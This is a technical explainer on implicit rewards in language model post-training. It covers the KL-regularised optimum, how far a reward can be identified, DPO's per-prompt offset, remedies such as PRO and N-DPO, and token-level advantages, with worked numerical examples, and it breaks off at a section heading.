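# Implicit rewards of language models: what the probabilities determine and what they leave open

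## Policies, rewards and the reference model

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Much of this later training, called post-training, relies on a reward, which is a number that is higher for better responses. If the training works, the finished model assigns more probability to high-reward responses than the starting model did.

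The same relation also works in reverse. Given a model before and after training, a short formula gives a reward for which the second model is the best possible result of training the first. This is called an implicit reward. Researchers use implicit rewards to train models without a separate scoring system, to score single words inside an answer, to transfer skills from one model to another, and to investigate what training has taught a model to favour. But many rewards lead to the same trained model, so a score computed from the two models' probabilities may partly reflect an arbitrary choice of reward.

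The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour predates language models. In machine learning it is called inverse reinforcement learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that a standard version of it is the same probabilistic model as dynamic discrete choice in econometrics, where economists try to infer, for example, what workers value from their choices between job offers.

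### Text as a sequence of choices

A user gives a language model a prompt, written x, and the model returns a response, written y. The model produces the response as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of the prompt "The color of the sky". The model picks the token "is", which is added to the end of the text, and then picks "blue". In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choices and rewards, the text so far is called the state and the next token is called the action. The new state is the old text plus the chosen token, so the result of each action can be known in advance, unlike in most reinforcement learning problems, where the environment responds unpredictably. Sun and van der Schaar stress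 that the reward is missing. A paragraph of prose has no built-in result, such as the winner of a board game, to supply one.

At each step the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

If "is" has probability 0.8 after the prompt and "blue" has probability 0.5 after that, the response "is blue" has probability 0.4. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, one term per token. (All logarithms below are natural ones.)

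A language model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x, is called a policy and written π(y|x). Two policies can differ a great deal on the same prompt. Lambert gives two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no post-training, continues with "George W. Bush" and then produces fragments of web text about the governor of Florida and a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. Both models can produce either text, but they assign very different probabilities to each.

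The reference model (π_ref) is the model that training starts from or keeps the policy close to. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task. They then collect human judgements on pairs of responses and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that outputs a score r(x,y) for a prompt x and a response y. Finally, they train the policy to score well. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, which also serves as the reference. The reward r(x,y) can instead come from a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, and the algebra below is the same for either source.

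### The objective and its optimum

Training for reward alone tends to go wrong. A reward model is only accurate on text like the text that its developers used to fit it, and a policy under pressure to score highly may end up, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, exploiting the reward model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues add a second danger, that the policy collapses onto a single high-scoring answer and loses its variety. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL:

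KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

This is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. It equals zero when the two distributions agree and is positive otherwise. For each prompt, training then aims to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = (expected reward under π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL coefficient β is a positive number. The larger it is, the more the KL penalty counts relative to the reward, and the closer the policy stays to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. Kang uses β for a discount factor instead. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, token-level implementations usually add the reward score at the end of the response and spread the KL penalty over the tokens. This gives the same total as applying the penalty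 to the whole response at once, because the log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens.

No search is needed to find the best policy, because the problem has an exact solution. The derivation here follows the one that Rafailov and colleagues give in their appendix. First, both parts of J are averages over responses drawn from π, so they fit into one average:

J(π) = E[ r(x,y) − β log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]

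Next, r can go inside the logarithm, because r equals β log exp(r/β):

J(π) = −β E[ log ( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) ) ]

The denominator looks like a distribution over responses, except that it does not add up to one. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that. The sum is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

and the repaired distribution is

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

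Substituting it into J gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical. The objective therefore has a unique maximum at π = π_opt, where its value is β log Z(x). *EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting a model's output to individual users, derives the same formula for π_opt with a Lagrange multiplier, and derives uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective.

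The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(reward/β), then rescales them to sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The formula is hard to use because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows 10⁵⁰ responses of ten tokens each. Nobody computes this sum exactly, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

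On a toy problem the sum is easy. Example 1 has one prompt and three possible answers, with β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| y₂ | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| y₃ | 0.25 | 1.386 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The rewards are the logarithms of 1, 2 and 4, so their exponentials are whole numbers. The fourth column adds up to 2, which is Z, and dividing by 2 gives the policy. Its expected reward is 0.866 and its KL from the reference is 0.173, so its objective is 0.693, which equals log 2. A policy identical to the reference model has no penalty, but its expected reward is only 0.520. A policy that always gives y₃ has a reward of 1.386 and a penalty of exactly 1.386, so its objective is 0. With β at 0.5 the penalty is smaller, and the optimal policy moves further from the reference, to about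 (0.09, 0.18, 0.73).

### From the policy back to a reward

Taking the logarithm of the optimum and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive when the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives a lower one. Anyone with both models can compute it. In Example 1, the implicit rewards of the three answers are −0.693, 0 and 0.693. Each is 0.693 less than the true reward, and this difference is log Z. An observer who has only the two models cannot compute log Z, because doing so requires the true reward.

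Three changes to the reward leave the policy the same. The first is adding a prompt offset, one number for all the responses to a given prompt. This changes Z(x), which is unknown, so the offset can't be recovered from the policy. The second is potential-based shaping, which can move credit from one token to another within a response when rewards attach to single tokens. The third is multiplying every reward and β by the same factor, since only r/β enters the formula. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* notes that β "can be absorbed into r".

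### Identification and estimation

An attempt to recover a reward can fail because the data are few, the labels noisy or the fit poor. More data or better methods reduce these estimation errors, but the freedoms just listed remain even without such errors. If two rewards lead to the same policy, records of behaviour are statistically the same under both, so no method can determine from those records which reward produced them. Kang describes this as "not a quirk of any particular estimator" but a fact about the model. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons. Often several rewards fit equally well even with unlimited data, and the reward is then only "partially identifiable".

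The term needs an exact meaning here. A quantity is identified if it takes the same value in every reward that would produce the observed policy from the given reference model. Take Example 1 with β known to be 1. The reward of y₃ is not identified, because the rewards (0, 0.693, 1.386) and (10, 10.693, 11.386) produce the same policy. The difference between the rewards of y₃ and y₁ is identified. It is 1.386 in both cases, and in every other case too, since Z(x) drops out when one response's reward is subtracted from another's:

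r(x,y) − r(x,y′) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β log [π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)]

Identification is an unusually clean question for language models. An economist has to estimate choice probabilities from a limited record of choices, but a researcher with the weights of two language models can run both on the same text and compute the probability of every token without sampling. Anything still unknown after that can be settled only with another kind of information.

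One assumption behind all of this is that the policy is the exact optimum of the objective. In a weak sense, this is true of any policy that gives every response positive probability. If we use the policy's own implicit reward as the reward, Z(x) equals one and the formula for the optimum returns the policy. Every such policy is therefore optimal for some reward, however its developers trained it, so we learn nothing about the training from this. The assumption matters when someone claims that the recovered reward is the one the developers used.

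Differences in implicit reward are guaranteed to match differences in the training reward only if training reaches the optimal policy, and it can easily fall short. Suppose training in Example 1 stops early, at the policy (0.35, 0.25, 0.40). The implicit rewards of y₃ and y₁ now differ by 0.827, while the rewards used in training differ by 1.386. The difference of 0.827 is correct for a reward that would make this policy optimal, but not for the reward used in training. Real training always has some gap of this sort, because the derivation lets the policy be any distribution for each prompt, while a network has to handle all prompts with one set of weights and a finite number of training steps.

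The other assumption is that the reference model gives every response positive probability. If π_ref is zero for some response, any policy that gives it positive probability has infinite KL, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes, so the optimal policy also gives it zero. The log ratio is then undefined, and any finite reward for that response would give the same optimal policy. The paper also shows that the optimal policy gives positive probability to every response that the reference model does, because restoring a small enough probability to a dropped response reduces the KL penalty by more than it can reduce the expected reward.

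Standard language models satisfy this second assumption in theory, because the function that produces their token probabilities never outputs exactly zero. The probability of a whole response can still be extremely small. A response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁰, so software adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. Generation settings that discard unlikely tokens do set some probabilities to exactly zero, but the text then comes from a different policy than the one the weights define.

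### Preferences between responses

Where developers want a reward for qualities such as helpfulness, they mostly do not ask people for numbers. They show a person two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Getting from such choices to a reward requires an assumption about how the two are connected, and the most common one is the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal to the difference of their rewards:

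P(y preferred to y′) = exp(r(x,y)) / [exp(r(x,y)) + exp(r(x,y′))] = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In Example 1 a judge prefers y₃ to y₁ with probability 4/5, and prefers y₃ to y₂, or y₂ to y₁, with probability 2/3. We can picture the judge as perceiving each response's reward with a random error and picking the response whose reward seems higher. The formula follows exactly if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail to the right. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents the model this way. Developers fit a reward model by adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

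The Bradley-Terry model restricts the preferences it can represent. If people choose y₃ over y₂ at odds of 2 to 1, and y₂ over y₁ at odds of 2 to 1, they must choose y₃ over y₁ at exactly 4 to 1. The model cannot fit circular preferences, and it may not fit the pooled choices of judges with opposed tastes. Its probabilities depend only on the difference between two rewards, so comparisons within a prompt give no information about a prompt offset, a constant added to the reward of every response to that prompt. The training method direct preference optimization relies on this property.

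### An example with two tokens

Example 1 treats each answer as a single block, so it doesn't help with questions about tokens. In Example 2, every answer has two tokens. The first is A or B. The second is c or d after A, and e or f after B. The reference model gives each option probability 0.5 at both steps, so each of the four answers has reference probability 0.25. The policy chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, it gives c and d probability 0.5 each. After B, it gives e probability 0.9 and f probability 0.1. With β = 1 again, the values for the four answers are as follows.

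| Answer | Reference probability | Policy probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ac | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.182 |
| Ad | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.182 |
| Be | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.365 |
| Bf | 0.25 | 0.04 | −1.833 |

The most probable answer, Be, starts with B, the less probable first token. A is more probable because both of its continuations are fairly good, while B leads to either the best of the four answers or by far the worst.

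## Direct preference optimization and the constant for each prompt

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a policy on human comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues saw that the unknown Z(x) cancels when people compare responses to the same prompt, so the policy can also serve as the reward model. Large projects such as Llama 3 and OLMo adopted the method (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*).

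### From comparisons to a loss

Suppose that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with some reward r, that π is the optimal policy for r, and that r̂(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] is its implicit reward. Let y_w be the response a judge prefers and y_l the one the judge rejects. Since β log Z(x) drops out of reward differences within a prompt, the implicit rewards can replace the true ones in the preference probability:

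P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l))

A program can compute the right-hand side from the two models' probabilities. In Example 1 the implicit rewards of y₃ and y₁ differ by 1.386, and σ(1.386) is 0.8, the same probability that the true rewards give.

DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l)).

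Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2. Each step pushes the log-probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, with a weight of β σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)). Apart from the factor β, this weight is the probability, according to the current policy, that the judge would prefer y_l, so the push is strongest for pairs that the implicit rewards rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model's text degenerate.

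Suppose that in Example 1 many judges compare y₃ with y₁, and four in five choose y₃. If the policy is optimal, each choice of y₃ pushes with weight 0.2, and each choice of y₁ pushes the other way with weight 0.8. The average push per comparison is then 0.8 × 0.2 toward y₃ and 0.2 × 0.8 toward y₁, so the pushes balance at the optimal policy, as they should.

### Equivalent rewards

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt alone:

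r′(x,y) − r(x,y) = f(x)

The function f can take a different value at each prompt, so a thousand prompts have a thousand free constants. Two lemmas state what equivalent rewards have in common.

By Lemma 1, two reward functions that differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt give the same preference probabilities. Adding f(x) to the rewards of both responses multiplies the top and bottom of the Bradley-Terry fraction by exp(f(x)), which cancels. The proof also covers the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several responses, so asking people to rank four answers instead of two would not reveal f(x) either.

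By Lemma 2, two rewards that differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt have the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) to the reward r(x,y) multiplies π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) by exp(f(x)/β). It multiplies the normalizing sum Z(x) by the same factor, so the factor cancels when we divide by Z(x).

By Theorem 1, if π_ref is positive everywhere, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref). Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class gives the implicit reward of the optimal policy for r. This reward is still in the class because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Training a policy through its implicit reward therefore excludes no class of rewards that a separate reward model could express.

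The reward that DPO picks out has a partition function of exactly 1, because

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β) = Σ_y π(y|x) = 1.

No other member of the class has this property. Adding f(x) multiplies the sum by exp(f(x)/β), which is 1 only if f(x) is zero.

Setting Z(x) to 1 is a convention, and others would work as well. Earlier developers of reward models often subtracted the average reward. Subtracting the average over the reference model's answers turns the rewards in Example 1 into (−0.520, 0.173, 0.866), while DPO's convention gives (−0.693, 0, 0.693). The zero point in DPO's convention also depends on β. At β = 0.5, the same true rewards lead to implicit rewards of (−0.852, −0.159, 0.534). All three lists have steps of 0.693 between neighbouring answers and differ only in their zero point.

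Lemma 2 does not rule out that some quite different reward, outside the class, leads to the same policy. But with β and π_ref fixed, none does. Suppose r and r′ both have π as their optimal policy, with partition functions Z and Z′. Then

r(x,y) − β log Z(x) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = r′(x,y) − β log Z′(x),

and so

r′(x,y) − r(x,y) = β log Z′(x) − β log Z(x).

The right-hand side does not contain y. The rewards that produce π are therefore exactly r̂(x,y) + f(x), for every possible f. For whole responses the prompt offset is the only freedom, and all differences within a prompt are identified. (With rewards on single tokens, the same offset is a case of potential-based shaping at the first token.)

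Lowering all three rewards in Example 1 by 5 shows this in numbers.

| Answer | New reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | −5.000 | 0.00337 | 0.25 | −0.693 |
| y₂ | −4.307 | 0.00337 | 0.25 | 0 |
| y₃ | −3.614 | 0.00674 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The third column now adds up to 0.0135 instead of 2, so log Z has fallen by exactly 5, from 0.693 to −4.307. The last two columns have not changed. Knowing the true reward of one response would be enough to determine log Z and the other rewards. For example, if we knew that the true reward of y₁ was 0, we could calculate that log Z was 0.693 and use it to find the other two rewards. Some methods do train on absolute scores. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) presents one that is designed so that Z can be calculated.

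The algebra also assumes that Z(x) exists. *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (2024) points out that a model can put some probability on strings that never end, so the sum that defines Z(x) may not exist. Capping the number of tokens removes the problem.

### What the level of the score measures

The zero point of the implicit reward is a convention, but the level of the scores on a prompt still has a definite meaning. It depends on how far the policy has moved. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, average the implicit reward over text drawn from the reference model. For whole responses the result is

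Σ_y π_ref(y|x) β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The arguments of this divergence are in the opposite order from those in the training penalty. The divergence is never negative, so the average score is zero if training left the policy unchanged on that prompt and below zero otherwise. In Example 1 the average is 0.5 × (−0.693) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.693 = −0.173.

The average implicit reward over the policy's own responses is β KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is positive and equals 0.173 in Example 1. (The two divergences usually differ in size, but they agree here because the policy is the reference model with the probabilities of y₁ and y₃ swapped.) The sign of an average implicit reward can thus depend on which model generated the responses.

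Neither average measures how good the answers are. Suppose all three answers to one prompt are excellent, with a reward of 10 each, and all three answers to another are dreadful, with a reward of −10 each. Training leaves the policy unchanged on both prompts, so all six implicit rewards are zero. Example 1 has a lower average than both only because its answers differ in quality. Ranking answers across prompts by implicit reward introduces this error.

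The identity also explains why developers had often seen the probability of the preferred responses fall during DPO training, although the method is supposed to favour them. Many developers prepare the reference model by fine-tuning it on the preferred responses, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend when the model that wrote the responses is not available. If the fine-tuned model reproduces the distribution of the preferred responses, their average implicit reward is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model.

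*From r to Q* tests this with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. When the model was fine-tuned first, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both declined while the gap between them grew. Without fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the implicit rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero. These results fit the prediction, but the identity is exact only for responses drawn from the reference model. It applies to the preferred responses in a dataset only as far as fine-tuning has made the reference model match their distribution. Even then, the implicit reward of any one response can rise, and the identity doesn't determine how large the average fall will be.

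### What a finite set of pairs leaves open

In the proof above, the policy was known and the reward was not. During training, the policy is unknown too, and many policies may fit a finite set of pairs equally well.

Suppose judges in Example 1 compare only y₂ and y₃, and choose y₃ two times in three. The reference model gives these two answers the same probability, so the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities under the policy. It is lowest when y₃ is twice as probable as y₂. Every policy of the form (1 − 3p, p, 2p), with p between 0 and 1/3, meets this condition. Three of them are:

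| Policy (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Implicit rewards | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) | −0.693, 0, 0.693 | 0.637 |
| (0.50, 0.167, 0.333) | 0, −0.405, 0.288 | 0.637 |
| (0.625, 0.125, 0.25) | 0.223, −0.693, 0 | 0.637 |

The top row is the optimal policy for the true reward. In the bottom row, y₁ has the highest implicit reward of the three answers but the lowest true reward. All three policies have the same gap between y₃ and y₂, which the judges gave information about.

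This problem differs from the prompt offset. An offset changes the reward but not the policy, whereas these three policies differ and would answer a user differently. Each policy fully determines its own reward differences, but those involving y₁ come from something other than the judges, such as the starting point of training or the way the network generalises. A few comparisons of y₁ with y₂ would determine p, but no number of comparisons within a prompt can determine the offset. In general, the data determine the reward difference between two responses only if a chain of comparisons links them, and most prompts in a preference dataset come with a single pair.

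Fisch and colleagues assume that each response appears in only one pair, with one label, and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. They prove that the policies that minimise the loss then include some that put nearly all their probability on responses absent from the data and almost none on the preferred ones. With only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows past odds of 2 to 1. If one judge has preferred y₃ to y₂, the optimal policy in Example 1 has a loss of 0.405, but the policy (0.99, 0.0001, 0.0099) has a loss of 0.010, even though it gives the worst answer 99% of the time. A larger β slows the drift towards such policies but does not change where it ends.

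This is a worst case, because real networks share parameters across responses and training usually stops long before the loss reaches its minimum. Fisch and colleagues argue that it is closer to practice than it looks, because a policy may have billions of parameters while each pair of responses has only one or a few labels. They propose training the implicit reward to match a separate reward model, which can also score unlabelled responses. Their loss still compares reward differences between responses to the same prompt, so it can help determine the policy but does not constrain the offset.

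### Likelihood underdetermination

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination: adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair leaves the DPO loss unchanged. They trace it to one part of the loss. For a pair with an implicit reward gap of d, where a fraction p of judges choose the first response, the average loss can be rewritten as

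−(p − ½) d + D(d) + log 2.

D(d) is the KL divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads with probability σ(d). It is zero when the gap d is zero and grows as the gap widens in either direction, so it limits the size of the gap. Only the first term depends on the judges' choices, and it rewards a gap in the direction they favour.

D needs no labels, so it can also be computed over unlabelled pairs. Over all possible pairs of responses, it is zero only if the policy equals the reference model. Ordinary DPO computes D over only the labelled pairs, where it is also zero for any policy that multiplies the reference probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor. Guo and colleagues show that using all possible pairs removes this freedom to rescale. At the optimum, if one exists, the ratio π/π_ref equals a constant C for every unlabelled response, and is above C for responses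 that judges favoured and below C for those they disfavoured.

Nobody can list all possible responses, so the practical method, PRO, treats the unlabelled ones as a single "hyper response" whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled ones. This preserves the result for the labelled responses. The method fixes only the total probability of the unlabelled responses, not how it is divided among them.

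In Example 1, the rule excludes the policy (0.625, 0.125, 0.25), in which the favoured answer y₃ has a lower ratio than the unlabelled y₁. It also excludes the true optimum, where the ratios are 0.5, 1 and 2, because y₂ lost its comparison but has a higher ratio than y₁. The reason is clear from the version of PRO for pairs, which is equivalent to DPO with made-up labels that count every comparison between a labelled and an unlabelled response as an even split. With equal weight on labelled and unlabelled responses, the unique minimum in Example 1 is about (0.50, 0.21, 0.29). This places y₁ between the other two by assumption and shrinks the gap between y₃ and y₂ from 0.693 to about 0.335.

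For real text, the lump of unlabelled responses contains almost all the probability. Two labelled responses of 500 tokens may have a combined probability near 10⁻¹⁵⁰, so C is practically 1. This fixes the level of the labelled scores, with favoured responses above zero and disfavoured ones below, but it barely constrains how the policy divides the remaining probability. Guo and colleagues argue that this matters little, because any single unlabelled response starts out so improbable that a moderate rise leaves it rare. But small rises across a very large number of similar responses could still add up.

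In their main test, they trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. With DPO at β = 0.1, responses became much longer and their win rate, as judged by another language model, fell. With PRO, length and win rate stayed close to their first measured values, and the probabilities of preferred responses rose. However, length is an indirect sign of underdetermination, because responses also grew from 113.6 to 235.6 tokens on average with KTO, which does not rely on contrasts within pairs and so should not have this problem.

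They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, choosing the best β for each method. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, the version of PRO for pairs scored 20.21% and DPO scored 18.36% after a correction for length. Without the correction, DPO was slightly ahead, at 19.80% to 19.56%. The largest difference was on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. PRO scored 29.02 on it and DPO scored 19.22. These results support PRO as a training method, but they are weaker evidence that underdetermination caused DPO's lower scores, because PRO also changes how strongly the policy is kept close to the reference model.

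### Holding the probability of a pair steady

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Learning*, on Apple's website, Im, Danieli and colleagues from Apple and the University of Wisconsin-Madison suggest that DPO's problems stem partly from a mismatch between the partition functions of the learned model and the optimal one. They argue that the partition function should stay at 1 throughout training because a language model's probabilities sum to 1, but no term in the DPO loss keeps it there. In the conference version, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), they attribute the problems to a lack of normalisation in the implicit reward.

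Their illustration has three answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and one label preferring B to A. DPO lowers both A and B and leaves C's raw likelihood alone. The total falls below 1, and C's share of it goes up. Read literally, this cannot happen in a language model. The final layer of the network normalises its output at every step, so the implicit reward has a partition function of exactly 1 before, during and after training, as the Z = 1 identity shows. What can fall is the combined probability of the labelled pair, and then the unlabelled answers rise by the same amount. So the hypothesis describes the same freedom as likelihood underdetermination, and the remedy does in fact act on the pair. It adds the penalty

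λ ( log { [π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)] / [π_ref(y_w|x) + π_ref(y_l|x)] } )²,

which is zero when the pair has the same total probability as under the reference model.

In Example 1, with y₂ and y₃ labelled, the penalty selects (0.50, 0.167, 0.333), the middle row of the earlier table. This policy is the unique solution for any positive λ, but again it is not the true optimum. Both labelled answers are better than y₁, so the optimal policy raises their total probability from 0.5 to 0.75 and is penalized for it. The penalty is 0.164λ for the optimal policy, compared with 0.083λ for the policy that ranks the worst answer first. Holding the total steady is right only if the labelled responses, as a group, are about as good as the unlabelled ones.

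For real text, Im and colleagues replace each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, because the raw probabilities are tiny and very sensitive to length. These means do not sum to 1 over all responses, which further weakens the link to the partition function.

They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and compared DPO with the penalised version, N-DPO. The first two rows below give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last row gives the average change from the reference model on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

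| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, win rate | 23.66 | 21.72 | 8.96 |
| N-DPO, win rate | 25.48 | 24.97 | 9.88 |
| DPO → N-DPO, change on other tests | −2.80 → −0.98 | −3.25 → +3.04 | −1.58 → +0.72 |

N-DPO does better throughout. The paper claims a relative gain of more than 20% in win rate for Llama, but these figures give 15%. N-DPO also divides log-probabilities by length, so the penalty is not its only difference from DPO. A separate comparison with λ set to zero isolates the penalty. In that comparison, Mistral gains 1.89 points, about the same as the 1.82 in the table, but Llama gains only 0.91 instead of 3.25, and OLMo 0.68 instead of 0.92. N-DPO's win rate on Llama is 29.41 there and 24.97 in the main results, so the two sets of figures evidently come from different settings. Adding the penalty to SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model,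 slightly lowered the length-controlled win rate on Mistral and Llama and raised it on OLMo.

Im and colleagues also examined which tokens lose probability. In the Llama model trained with DPO, most tokens had log ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10. A few tokens account for much of the fall in a response's probability, which may be why the generated text improves even as the preferred responses become less likely. The penalty made these extreme values milder in Llama, but in Mistral they became worse, with the average outlier going from −4.1 to −6.0. However, the two Mistral runs also used different learning rates and values of β.

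Other methods set the level of the scores directly. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) gives the loss for one of them, Cal-DPO, which pulls the log ratio of the preferred response towards 1/(2β) and that of the rejected one towards −1/(2β). The developers of the LFM2 language models use a family of losses with an optional absolute term that can "anchor generation probabilities", according to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). Targets like Cal-DPO's are the same for every prompt, so a pair of excellent answers gets the same two scores as a pair of poor ones. The prompt offset in people's own rewards is therefore no easier to recover than under plain DPO.

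## Token scores from a preference-trained model

DPO learns from judgements of whole responses, but the implicit reward of a response is a sum with one term for each token, β log [π(token) / π_ref(token)]. Reading each term as a grade for its token would show which words made an answer good or bad. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues support this reading with a theory and some examples. They show that each term measures the token's advantage. But other ways of assigning rewards to tokens, some of which rank the tokens quite differently, lead to exactly the same policy.

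### The tree of prefixes

All possible responses to one prompt form a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch adds one token, and each branching point is a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the text so far. A path ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. In Example 2 the tree has a root, two further prefixes (A and B) and four endpoints. The text can never return to an earlier prefix, because each token makes it longer. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (Dai, Xie and Hovy, 2018) had already described text generation this way, as a deterministic process of string concatenation.

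Now let each token have its own reward, r(s,a), where s is the prefix and a is the token. The reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' rewards.

The soft value V(s) is the most that a policy can still achieve from prefix s, counting future reward minus the future KL penalty. It is zero at the end of every response, where nothing is left to gain. Everywhere else we can compute it by working backwards. Write s′ for the prefix that results from adding a to s. Choosing a brings r(s,a) now and V(s′) later, so each prefix poses the same one-step problem as a whole prompt did before, with r(s,a) + V(s′) in the place of the reward. The solution also has the same form:

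V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp([r(s,a) + V(s′)] / β)

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp([r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)] / β)

Taking the logarithm of the second line gives the central equation of *From r to Q*:

β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the advantage, which is what the policy can achieve after choosing a, including the reward for a itself, minus what it could achieve before choosing. If we add up this equation along a response, the intermediate V terms cancel. Only V at the root remains, and it equals β log Z(x), so we recover the formula for whole responses.

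### Why B scores below zero

Token-level training usually assigns all reward to the last token. If Example 2 does the same, the rewards are 0.182 for c and d, 0.365 for e and −1.833 for f. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) also assigns the reward to the last token, for language models that act in interactive environments, and uses a backward calculation like the one above to pass credit to earlier tokens.

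When reward comes only at the end, the soft value V of a text is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/β) over many completions by the reference model. (*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses "soft value" for the average itself, before the logarithm.) After B, the reference model writes e half the time and f half the time, so the average is 0.5 × 1.44 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.8 and V is log 0.8, or −0.223. After A, the average is 1.2 and V is 0.182. At the root, the average is 1 and V is zero.

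The advantage of B is therefore 0 − 0.223 − 0 = −0.223, which matches the log ratio, log (0.4/0.5). B gets a negative score, although the best answer, Be, starts with it, because the KL penalty after B exceeds the expected reward. After B, the policy chooses e nine times in ten, which gives an expected reward of 0.145 but incurs a KL penalty of 0.368. After A, it can match the reference model and still have an expected reward of 0.182, with no penalty.

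So the score of B depends on what tends to follow it. B itself need not be wrong, and this version of the reward assigns it exactly zero.

### Potential-based shaping

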